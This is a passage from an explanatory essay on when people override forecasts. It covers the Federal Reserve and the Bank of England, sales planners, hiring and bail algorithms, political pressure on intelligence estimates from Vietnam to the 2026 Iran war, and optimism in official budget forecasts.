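The committee's record has improved. Even in the Romers' data, its growth forecasts contained no useful information before 1991 and a good deal afterwards. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, and had done so more when economic conditions were unfavourable or uncertain. They explain, in a passage quoted in Unassuming Economist's *The FOMC versus the Staff, Revisited* (2018), that judgement can make up for the limits of a model, especially when events have no close precedent. According to the same passage, judgement can also introduce psychological biases. A committee in a crisis can't easily tell whether its judgement is making up for the model's limits or introducing bias.

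Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023) extended the comparison to 2017 in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper. The table shows their weights beside those Romer and Romer found for the shorter period.

| Variable | Staff, 1979–2001 | Committee, 1979–2001 | Staff, 1979–2017 | Committee, 1979–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
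| Unemployment | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Growth | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.54 |

The staff still leads on inflation, but by less. On unemployment the committee now has the larger weight, but neither weight is reliably different from zero. Since the longer period includes the shorter one, the committee must have done considerably better after 2001 to shift the averages this far. Nobody has shown why, though Romer and Romer had raised the possibility that the committee's forecasts would improve as more economists and professional forecasters joined it.

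Filippou and colleagues counted how often the word "risk" appeared in 77 transcripts of committee meetings and in the staff's written commentary for the same meetings, then added both counts to the regression. When the committee talked more about risk, unemployment tended to be higher and growth lower than the numerical forecasts alone would have suggested. Adding the two counts raised the share of variation the regression explained from 68% to 76% for unemployment and from 36% to 43% for growth. The counts made almost no difference for inflation, though a wider set of measures of the text did help.

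Adding anything to a regression improves its fit to past data, and Filippou and colleagues tried more than ten measures of the text, so the gain in real forecasting would probably be smaller. But their result suggests that some of what the committee knew was missing from its published numbers. A member who thinks growth will most likely be 2.5%, but sees an unusual danger of a recession, submits 2.5%, and anyone who scores only that figure will conclude that the member added nothing.

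### The Bank of England's shared forecast

The Federal Reserve is unusual in having two separate forecasts to compare. At the Bank of England, staff and policymakers produce a single forecast together. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), a review by a former chair of the Federal Reserve, describes the process. Staff present a draft to the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, three or four weeks before the decision. Members question the assumptions and add their own judgements over several more meetings. They sign off the forecast about a week before the decision, and the Bank publishes it as the committee's.

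This makes it hard to find out whether the members' changes help. Even the staff's first draft contains earlier changes, because each round normally starts from the previous forecast and keeps its judgements. In recent years, for example, members came to believe that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly and for longer than the models allowed, so they changed the forecasts for both. That belief could be knowledge the models lacked, but Bernanke warns that people who keep correcting a model by hand may overlook a fault in it or a change in the economy. He recommends that the staff regularly trace large errors to their sources. He also suggests rerunning past forecasts to separate the errors caused by judgements from those caused by outside assumptions, which would amount to measuring forecast value added. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is one result of the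 review.

Bernanke did not find that policymakers' heavy involvement had made the Bank a worse forecaster than others. Its accuracy fell sharply in the early 2020s, but so did that of six other central banks, all of which seem to involve policymakers less. But the pandemic and the jump in energy prices surprised everybody, so those years are a poor test of how policymakers' involvement affects accuracy.

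Some of the Bank's forecasts were nobody's best guess. By convention, the forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect and that the government will do only what it has announced. In August 2022 the Bank therefore had to assume that the government would not help households with soaring energy bills, although people generally expected it to. As a result, the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession. Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* describes the Bank's forecast as a mixture of staff and committee views that possibly no one believes.

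The Bank has since gone further than Bernanke proposed. He wanted it to publish alternative scenarios alongside the main forecast, but its April 2026 report had only scenarios, as Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, points out in the speech *Central reservations*. A scenario is difficult to score unless its assumptions come true, so outsiders have little to check when a bank publishes only scenarios. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions to the review from people who follow the Bank closely. They report discussion of an option the review left aside, giving the staff ownership of the forecast, which would at least create two sets of numbers to compare.

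### What happens when planners change sales forecasts

Businesses offer far more data than central banks because a manufacturer may forecast demand for thousands of products every month. Software usually produces the first figure, and a planner can change it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average.

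The improvement was modest for the work involved. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an earlier article on the four companies, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report that planners at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the software's forecasts. A pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. The changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points across the three companies where they helped.

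That average combines some very useful changes with many useless ones. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a large change takes courage. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to answer for it if it goes wrong, so he probably does it only when he has heard about something definite, such as a big promotion. Planners often seemed to make small changes to show that they had looked at the number. If this explanation is right, telling planners to make bigger changes won't improve a company's forecasts, because large changes help only when planners have good reasons for them.

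Direction mattered even more, with downward changes much more likely to improve a forecast than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, meaning that sales came in below the software's figure. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that if the three companies had kept the downward changes and banned the upward ones, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. They don't recommend a ban, since demand is sometimes about to rise.

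Part of this difference may come from how they measured error. A forecast of 150 is 200% too high if sales turn out to be 50, but a forecast of 50 is only 67% too low if sales turn out to be 150, although both miss by 100 units. Percentage errors therefore count more heavily against a planner who goes too high. Sales records can also make downward changes look more accurate than they were. Suppose the software forecasts 100, a planner cuts it to 80, and the company stocks 80 and sells them all. The override looks perfect in the records even if 100 customers wanted the product. But the size of the percentage error can't explain why so many upward changes went in the wrong direction, so optimism probably accounts for much of the gap.

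At the fourth company, a national retailer, planners' upward changes raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. The planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and calling that figure a forecast. Like the manufacturer Geurts described, they were more worried about running out than about having too much. Ellison and Sargent's argument applies here too, and in this case the researchers could ask the people concerned. The larger error therefore doesn't show that the planners were bad at predicting sales. But they had never defined what their figure meant or worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable, so a colleague could easily have mistaken it for the most likely level of sales.

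*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) later applied the same tests to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, with less encouraging results. Changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, especially when they were large. There was only weak evidence that planners made effective use of knowledge missing from the model, although that knowledge is the usual reason for letting them change its forecasts. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or of little use in predicting sales.

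Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt planners to override the next one. A planner who sees that last month's forecast was far too low naturally wants to raise this month's. But a single large error may be chance, and forecasting software commonly takes the latest sales into account already. In that case, a planner who raises the forecast again counts the same surprise twice, like the mayor who adjusts for a hospital that the consultants already knew about.

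### Hiring and bail

Inflation figures are published whatever the committee decides, but as Véliz points out, nobody learns how a rejected job applicant would have done. Nor does anyone learn whether a defendant kept in jail would have come to court. A manager who hires someone over an applicant with a higher test score may feel vindicated when the new hire does well, but the rejected applicant might have done better.

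In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, such as work in call centres. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Replacing workers was expensive, so the firms cared a great deal about how long they stayed. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer than those hired before.

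Hoffman, Kahn and Li couldn't score each exception, so they compared managers. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had overruled the test because of something they noticed in an interview, those who did it more often should have ended up with workers who were at least as good. The result therefore fits bias or mistakes better than superior knowledge. It is an average, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster work, but the researchers found no sign of this in the output figures they had for some of the workers.

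In an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Many courts give the judge a computer-generated prediction of the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Suppose 100 defendants have the same low score, and a judge overrides the recommendation to release them by detaining the 20 who worry her most. Of the 80 she releases, 8 miss court. If she judges risk well, many of the other 20 would have missed court too, but if her choices were no better than random, only about 2 would have. Her record is the same in both cases because the 20 she detained had no chance to miss court.

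Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so researchers can compare judges to see whether one chose well whom to detain. Suppose a judge detains 20 of 100 defendants, and 8 of the 80 she releases miss court. A colleague gets 100 similar defendants and releases them all. If 18 of them miss court, the first judge's 20 detainees probably included about 10 who would have done so, which means she chose well. She chose no better than chance if only 10 of the colleague's defendants miss court. Real judges seldom release everybody, so researchers have to estimate how many defendants would miss court if all were released. They do this by extrapolating from the pattern among more and less lenient judges, and the result depends partly on how they extrapolate.

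Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used this approach in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of bail judges in a large American city. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it didn't have and to react less to dramatic recent events.

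These results cover only the accuracy of predictions of misconduct, and judges have other things to consider. A judge may detain someone who is unlikely to offend because the possible offence is terrible, or release a riskier defendant who is the only carer for a child. Judges who disagree about such decisions may differ in their values, as the two cities did in the rail example. But a judge who says she can see that a defendant is dangerous is making a forecast, and for most of the judges in this study such forecasts were of little use.

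### When overrides help

Overrides do best when the person making them knows something specific that the forecaster lacked. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm fit this description, and so do planners who make a large change because of a promotion missing from the software's data. But planners with access to such information often used it badly. They may correctly predict that sales will rise but greatly overestimate the increase, like the manager who raised the forecast from 100 to 130. When past changes have gone in the right direction but too far, a firm can correct for this by accepting only part of each new one. In their 2025 analysis, Fildes and colleagues found that statistically removing bias from the planners' adjusted forecasts made them more accurate.

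Unprecedented conditions can also be a good reason to override a forecast, because models are fitted to past data. Binder and Wetzel's results support this for the Federal Reserve. But this reason is dangerous, since almost any principal can claim that this time is different. A council has much better grounds for raising a ridership forecast if its bus network has changed since the consultants collected their data than if it can say only that these are unusual times.

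Feedback should help people learn which of their reasons are sound, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. A judge never sees how the defendants she detained would have behaved if released, so she can go on making the same mistake for years. Planners do see their sales every month and still make poor changes to the software's forecasts, perhaps because they can't tell from a sales figure alone whether the software would have been closer. They need a record of their own errors alongside the software's. None of these studies randomly assigned some people to receive such a record and others to go without. The closest is Friedman's experiment with NATO officials, whose accuracy improved slightly after they spent two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been.

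How soon a record of overrides becomes useful depends on how often someone makes them. If a planner's changes improve the forecast 60% of the time, it takes about 100 independent changes to distinguish that from chance. A planner at a food manufacturer might make that many in a month. The Federal Reserve's committee forecast each variable only 68 times in more than two decades, which left even its average contribution uncertain. A mayor may override only one ridership forecast in her career, so she can't build a record of her own. She can still look at what happened when other cities overrode their consultants, if those cities kept the original forecasts.

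## Political leaders who contradict, suppress or punish estimates

Political leaders can ignore intelligence estimates they distrust. President Richard Nixon stopped reading his daily intelligence summary. In 2004 the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the American intelligence agencies, warned President George W. Bush's administration that the insurgency in occupied Iraq was growing and that the occupation was the cause. Robert Hutchings, who then chaired the council, recalls in a passage quoted by Pielke in *The Politicization of Intelligence* that no policymakers wanted to consider this unwelcome judgement.

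Some leaders go further and press analysts to change an estimate, publish only the convenient parts, or remove the people responsible for it. Scholars call this politicization, the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences. It can cause a scandal, and it damages a source of information that the leader may need later. It is odd that leaders take these risks when they are free to ignore the estimate.

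### Why leaders don't just ignore the estimate

Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, argues that leaders change estimates to persuade other people. A president who has promised to win a war needs Congress, voters and the president's own party to keep supporting it. Secret intelligence helps because outsiders can't check it and tend to assume that people with access to it are better informed. But honest estimates are full of doubts, and if an intelligence agency openly disagrees with the president, critics will quote it.

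Rovner expects politicization only when a leader has publicly committed to a policy and faces a "critical constituency", a domestic group that could wreck the policy or the leader's career. Otherwise, the leader either can still change course or has no critics to win over. When both conditions are strong, Rovner expects blunt pressure instead of hints.

Prendergast's manager at least wanted the truth. Rovner's leader may know perfectly well that the analysts have a case.

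Rovner tests the theory partly on President Lyndon Johnson's treatment of two estimates about Vietnam. In 1964 analysts disputed the domino theory, the belief that if South Vietnam fell to communism its neighbours would follow. This belief was a main argument for American involvement, yet Johnson's officials simply ignored the analysts. It was an election year, Johnson was avoiding firm commitments, and few voters were paying attention. In 1967, when the CIA challenged the official count of enemy forces, Johnson's officials made the agency back down. By then he had committed to a costly strategy, and Congress, his party and a growing antiwar movement were all questioning it.

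Perhaps intelligence chiefs give way when they get too close to power, which would also explain this pair of cases. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1967, regularly attended Johnson's policy discussions, while the director in 1964 had a cold relationship with the president. Nixon's presidency counts against this explanation. Nixon despised the CIA and kept Helms at a distance, yet in 1969 his administration still pressed the agencies for a more alarming estimate of a Soviet missile.

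Rovner studied six cases, and leaders politicized the estimates in five of them. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the cases about the circumstances in which politicization happens, but little about how often leaders in those circumstances leave their analysts alone. They may usually do so, since presidents often commit themselves to contested policies.

### How leaders bend an estimate

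The crudest method is direct pressure, in which a leader or an aide tells analysts what to conclude or appoints people who will reach that conclusion. Because direct pressure leaves witnesses and sometimes documents, it is easy to recognise and probably rare.

Leaders can also signal which answer they want by asking the same question repeatedly, welcoming one kind of answer, and no longer inviting the analysts who give the other kind. Such signals are hard to prove because a conscientious reader may behave in much the same way. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, closely edited analysts' drafts and sent many back. Gates said he was demanding more rigour, but some analysts believed he was passing on only hawkish conclusions.

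Leaders who publish selectively leave the secret estimate unchanged but show the public only the parts that help them. In July 2026 President Donald Trump alleged in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and his administration released raw intelligence reports to support his claim. The intelligence agencies had jointly concluded that Beijing did not intend to try to affect the election. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, points out that one CIA note in the release had no date, no named office and no description of its sources, so readers couldn't tell how far to trust it. Curlee is a former CIA analyst who worked in the White House under both Joe Biden and Trump.

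When a leader retaliates for an estimate by firing an analyst or revoking the security clearance that intelligence officers need to work, colleagues see what may happen to them if they reach an unwelcome conclusion. The retaliation doesn't change what the analyst has already written.

Analysts can politicize estimates too, by slanting or leaking them to sabotage a policy they dislike. Rovner describes a cycle in which leaders who fear sabotage look for analysts who will give the "right" answer, the other analysts take this as manipulation, and both sides become more hostile.

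Some of these disputes are about estimates of present fact, such as the size of an army, rather than forecasts, such as when the army will run out of recruits. An estimate of fact can sometimes be checked within days, by an inspector or against a captured document, while a leader who dislikes a forecast can always ask people to wait and see. But many forecasts rest on estimates of fact, so a leader who changes an estimate also changes the forecasts based on it.

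| Dispute | Question of fact | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1967 | How many fighters did the enemy have? | When would it lose them faster than it could replace them? |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Did Iraq have banned weapons? | When might it get a nuclear bomb? |
| Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | None | Would the storm affect Alabama? |
| Tren de Aragua, 2025 | Was Venezuela's government directing the gang? | None |
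| Bombing of Iran, 2025 | How badly had the bombs damaged the nuclear sites? | How long would Iran need to recover? |
| Iran war, 2026 | None | Would the regime survive, and would Iran close the Strait of Hormuz? |

### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

By 1967 the United States was trying to wear down the communist forces in South Vietnam. Officials forecast that the enemy would soon reach a "crossover point", after which it would lose fighters faster than it could replace them. The military command in Saigon put enemy strength at just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who worked from captured documents, thought there were perhaps twice as many.

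Much of the gap came from whether to count part-time village militia and political organisers. The military wanted to exclude them because they were mostly untrained and barely armed. The CIA wanted to count them because they supplied recruits and laid booby traps, which by Adams's estimate caused a fifth of American casualties. Both positions were defensible. In August the two sides nearly agreed to list the groups separately, which would have given a total of 431,000 by the military's figures or 491,000 by the CIA's.

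The objection that sank this compromise was mostly about how the press would interpret the higher number. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history published by the CIA, quotes a cable of 20 August in which General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander in Vietnam, wrote, "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months." He warned that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the higher number and proposed omitting the militia. In September George Carver, who led the CIA's delegation to Saigon, cabled that the military was "stone-walling, obviously under orders" to keep the total below 300,000. Within days, after a message from Helms, Carver gave in. When another CIA officer questioned the official figures, Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow told him, "I'm sorry you won't support your president."

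The final estimate put enemy strength at 223,000 to 248,000 fighters and, contrary to normal practice, had no footnote recording the CIA's disagreement. It left the militia out of enemy strength but included them in enemy losses, which it put at 170,000. The crossover point looked close because those losses were more than two-thirds of the official force, though they were less than 40% of either total in the abandoned compromise.

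In November, General William Westmoreland, the American commander, used the estimate to argue that the United States was winning and might begin withdrawing within two years. At the end of January 1968, the communists launched the Tet Offensive across South Vietnam, on a scale hard to reconcile with an enemy close to exhaustion.

The political scientist James Wirtz doubts that this was politicization. He argues that the CIA's methods were poor, that the military had always been responsible for such counts, and that the White House let the dispute continue for months when it could have imposed a number. Rovner answers that officials who only wanted a better estimate would have accepted the August compromise, which showed the range of uncertainty. The cables support Rovner, since Abrams worried about what newspapers would print, not about whether the militia existed.

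Helms later wrote that Johnson could have recited both sides' arguments from memory, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had privately asked the CIA for its own assessments of enemy strength. The low number was meant for Congress and the public. A higher number might not have prevented the surprise at Tet. According to the CIA history, the agency's Saigon office warned that a general offensive was coming, but headquarters disagreed and senior officials ignored the warning.

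### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical weapons, possessed biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They also thought Iraq might acquire a nuclear weapon before 2010. American and British forces invaded the following March. Experts who then searched the country found no such stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

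President Bush appointed a commission to find out why the agencies had been so wrong. Its members questioned the analysts closely and concluded in a 2005 report that none had changed a judgement because of political pressure. The analysts all denied having done so, and many said they couldn't see how anyone could have reached a different conclusion from the evidence. But the commission described a "climate" in which everyone assumed that Saddam Hussein had kept his weapons and that war was coming, and in which analysts accepted doubtful reports too readily. One participant from the Department of Energy said the department "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

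In an essay for FPRI, a foreign-policy institute, Rovner reads the same events as politicization. Until mid-2002, Rovner writes, analysts suspected Iraq of keeping some weapons but were candid about how little they knew. Then officials began asking the same questions repeatedly, some analysts concluded that they wanted a particular answer, and the doubts disappeared from the estimates. Earlier estimates had never put the chemical stockpile above 100 tons. The new upper figure of 500 tons was based on what Iraq had owned before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information.

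The two accounts partly differ over what counts as pressure. In *Analysts and Policymakers*, Wald (2006), a member of the commission, acknowledges that the commission used a narrow definition, asking only whether judgements had changed because policymakers intervened. Wald also concedes that the analysts' denials don't settle the matter, since people can deceive themselves about their motives. The forensic experts who couldn't see their own allegiance to a client deceived themselves in the same way.

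Rovner's evidence on timing is weaker than it looks. Satellite images seemed to show more activity at suspected chemical sites, and analysts mistook this for new evidence. Wald explains that the apparent increase was probably at least partly because the satellites were photographing the sites more often. Pressure to conform was also not limited to the weapons analysts. In 2004, 17% of analysts in the CIA's main unit on such weapons said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23% of all CIA analysts.

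Among the critics, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlighted the commission's own account of two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" about Curveball, an Iraqi defector whose stories of mobile weapons laboratories were false. Wald places the removals after the invasion, when the analysts were pushing the agency to repudiate its earlier work. The removals can help explain why the CIA was slow to admit its mistake, but not why it made the mistake in 2002.

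The evidence that leaders published intelligence selectively is much stronger. The commission's finding does not address this, because its mandate did not cover how leaders used the intelligence. Wald reports that the public version of the estimate left out fifteen of the forty caveats in the secret version. In Britain, where Tony Blair's government faced more opposition to a war, officials planned a public dossier on Iraq's weapons. FPRI quotes a press officer's suggestion that they issue it in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the country's senior intelligence body, because this "makes it more interesting to the media". Rovner's theory predicts this use of intelligence. Analysts in both countries already believed that Iraq had weapons, so leaders probably did not create that belief, but they presented it to the public with far more certainty than the evidence allowed.

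### A hurricane forecast for Alabama

On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the American coast, President Trump wrote on Twitter that Alabama was among the states that would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". Worried residents contacted the National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, which announced that the state would see no impacts from the storm. Dorian stayed far to the east of Alabama.

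Trump insisted for days that he had been right. On 6 September the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham office for speaking in absolute terms inconsistent with the official probabilities.

NOAA publicly corrected Birmingham's error but not Trump's. The correction had a little merit, because NOAA's forecasts had shown a slight chance of tropical-storm winds in part of Alabama. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a forecaster's average penalty for misstating a probability is the square of the error. If the chance was 5% and Trump's "most likely" meant 80%, the penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025 for Birmingham's 0% and 0.75² = 0.5625 for Trump's 80%, which is 225 times as large.

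The Commerce Department oversees NOAA. Its inspector general found that the department ran the drafting of the statement after the White House chief of staff asked for a correction or an explanation, and that it largely left the weather service out. A separate inquiry by the National Academy of Public Administration concluded that Neil Jacobs, then NOAA's acting head, and a senior communications official had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. In 2025 the Senate confirmed Jacobs as head of the agency.

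This was direct pressure, and it fits Rovner's theory in a small way, because the president had committed himself in public and the press was mocking him for it. The pressure came too late to change the forecast, but the danger was that a local office might hesitate to tell people they were safe when the next storm came.

### Removing the people responsible

Soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, who passed on the request as a White House official, says the request's wording nearly matched the conditions of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a war or invasion. Trump invoked the act in March. In April the council concluded that Venezuela's president,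 Nicolás Maduro, was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States.

The question was about present fact, and the administration needed a particular answer to defend the deportations in court. Judges could block the policy, so they were a critical constituency in Rovner's sense. According to Curlee, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the assessment, and he refused. The assessment became public in early May. About a week later Gabbard removed him and his deputy, but the assessment stood. Pielke notes that the administration didn't strictly need the answer it wanted, since it could have deported people under other laws.

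In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Trump announced that they had been "obliterated". An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) suggested that the bombs had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. The agency said it had low confidence in this estimate, and the CIA's director soon cited newer intelligence that Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities. In August the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Curlee attributes the dismissal to the assessment, though officials said only that Hegseth had lost confidence in Kruse.

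Kruse's agency had estimated the extent of the damage and forecast how long recovery would take. Nobody outside government can say how accurate either judgment was. But by February 2026 Trump's advisers were telling him that a new attack offered a rare chance to dismantle Iran's nuclear programme, which suggests that the first attack had not obliterated it.

The administration says it is correcting biased analysis, and it has some grounds for saying so. Intelligence officers have political opinions, and Rovner warns against treating them as "stoic truth-seekers". In 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered a review of the agencies' finding that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. Even Curlee, a severe critic, accepts that the review identified real problems. The original team had worked to a rushed timetable, excluded too many colleagues, and included a dossier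 of unverified allegations about Trump over the objections of senior analysts. On Tren de Aragua, the FBI partly dissented from the council, judging that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members to migrate.

But flaws in how analysts worked don't show that their conclusion was wrong. A bipartisan Senate committee, whose members included Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state, examined the 2016 assessment and endorsed it. The FBI's dissent was narrower than the claim the White House wanted, since corrupt officials can help a gang without their government directing an invasion. Officials told reporters that whistleblowers had accused the council's acting chair of political bias. That would be a reason to examine the work more closely, but it isn't evidence about what Venezuela's government did. The agencies have written standards and an ombudsman for such complaints.

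A fairer test is whether the administration applied the same standards to analysis it liked. The CIA withdrew 19 finished reports, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, because Ratcliffe said they fell short on objectivity. The administration then released the undated, unsourced note on China. Both facts come from Curlee, who is not neutral, but they suggest that officials enforced the standards mainly when they disliked the conclusion.

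### The warnings before the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Trump said the war would be over within six weeks. In late August Iran's Revolutionary Guard still controlled the country and was still attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. By then the fighting had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members.

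After a war goes badly, stories of ignored warnings tend to appear. People who gave vague advice may remember it as precise, so it matters whether each warning became public before or after the outcome was known.

The warning about the regime's survival passes this test. About a week before the war, the National Intelligence Council completed a classified report on the likely effects of an attack. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026), the council thought that neither limited airstrikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring in a new government, even if Iran's leaders died. The Times of Israel's *US intel assessment before war said assault on Iran unlikely to topple* (2026) adds that the council also thought the opposition was unlikely to take power. Two people described the report to the Associated Press, and three confirmed it to the Washington Post, whose article the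 Daily Herald carried as *Intel report warns large-scale war ‘unlikely’ to oust Iran’s regime*. These sources were anonymous and may have wanted to discredit the war. But their accounts appeared within ten days of the first strikes, when nobody knew whether the regime would last, so they can't be the result of hindsight.

The warning about the strait is less certain. In late August the Wall Street Journal reported that Gabbard had met Trump in the Oval Office days before the attack and had warned him about Hormuz, about strikes on American forces and allies, and about Khamenei's successor. By then, people familiar with the meeting knew which of these dangers had materialised. Two summaries of the report also differ on how strong the warning was. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) says Iran "would likely" move to close the strait, while The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard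 warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* says it "might". A president should plan on a closure if told it is likely, but learns very little if told only that it might happen. Still, Iran had threatened to close the strait for decades, so someone probably mentioned the risk.

Gabbard's warning about the succession is the hardest to score. She reportedly said that killing Khamenei could produce a harder-line government that was more willing to seek nuclear weapons, and almost any outcome is consistent with "could". Khamenei's son Mojtaba took over and has shown no sign of surrendering, but that doesn't show that he wants a bomb more than his father did.

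The reports suggest that some officials were still willing to forecast these crises, although Curlee argues that firings and revoked clearances had left no one willing to do so. The council delivered an unwelcome estimate nine months after Gabbard removed its acting chair, and Gabbard herself reportedly gave Trump the most specific warnings. Retaliation may have kept other analysts quiet, but there is no record of the estimates they chose not to write.

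Trump's decision to attack doesn't by itself show that he rejected the warnings. He could have accepted that the regime had only a 20% chance of falling and still attacked because he thought its fall would do more than four times as much good as failure would do harm. He could also have thought that damaging Iran's forces and nuclear sites was worth a war even if the regime survived. Barack Obama likewise ordered the bin Laden raid on odds that he called a coin flip. Many people would object to how Trump weighed the outcomes, but they would be disagreeing with his values rather than his reading of the forecast.

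Trump's public statements point more towards an override. He called on Iranians to overthrow their government, talked of choosing its next leader, and promised a short war. Someone who believed the council's estimate would have had little reason to expect any of these outcomes. But according to Rovner's theory, leaders selling a war tend to sound more confident than they are, so there is reason for caution here too.

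Trump seems to have accepted that there would be trouble in the Strait of Hormuz but relied on a more optimistic forecast of what would follow. Officials who attended the meetings said that Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, repeatedly assured him that they could manage any complications. The Jerusalem Post reports that Trump echoed their confidence. He therefore overrode Gabbard's forecast, though the rival forecast came from the people responsible for fighting the war. Other senior officials had warned him about casualties, limited weapons stocks and an overstretched military.

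Vice President JD Vance suggested a way to act without first settling which forecast was right. He reportedly argued for negotiating first, because talks would cost less than a war and, if they failed, Trump could still attack with more legitimacy. Trump considered the idea but preferred the Pentagon's more "decisive" options. If Trump had written down before the attack how likely he thought the regime was to fall and how long he expected trouble in the strait to last, it would be much easier to tell whether he disagreed with the forecasts or accepted the risk.

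## Making forecasters independent of those who use their forecasts

Gabbard could remove the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council because he worked in an organisation she ran, and Johnson's aides could pressure Helms because Johnson could replace him. Whoever commissions a forecast usually has four powers over the forecaster: appointing them, setting their pay or budget, deciding what the public sees, and dismissing them or closing their office. Making a forecaster independent means giving some or all of these powers to someone who doesn't need the forecast to come out a particular way.

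Suppose the state government, rather than the council, hires the consultants for the rail line, pays them a fixed fee and publishes their report on a date set in advance. The councillors still decide whether to build, and they can go ahead despite a 20% chance of failure, as the larger city reasonably did. The consultants may still be wrong or have their own views on rail, but they no longer earn anything by agreeing with the transport director, and the director can't withhold their report.

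Budget forecasts are the best evidence of how much that reason matters, because many governments publish them every year and the accounts later show what happened.

### Optimism in official budget forecasts

A finance ministry that forecasts fast growth also forecasts high tax revenue, so it can promise more spending without admitting to a larger deficit. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries, most of them European, with the actual results. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic, and longer-range forecasts were more so.

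| Forecast horizon | Budget balance too optimistic by (% of GDP) | Growth too optimistic by (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two years | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Three years | 1.5 | 1.8 |

In Frankel's data, each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast worsened the budget by about half a percent of GDP. Optimism about growth therefore accounts for roughly 0.9 of the 1.5 in the bottom row. The American and British three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP, about the size of their actual deficits, so both governments repeatedly forecast that the deficit would disappear. In 2001 the White House predicted surpluses totalling nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

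Forecasts were also more optimistic in booms. For each percent that output was above its long-run trend, the three-year budget forecast was too high by another 0.3% of GDP. A few governments were too pessimistic. Canada's government overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps because it had promised to balance the budget and feared missing the target, much as Geurts's manufacturer feared running out of stock.

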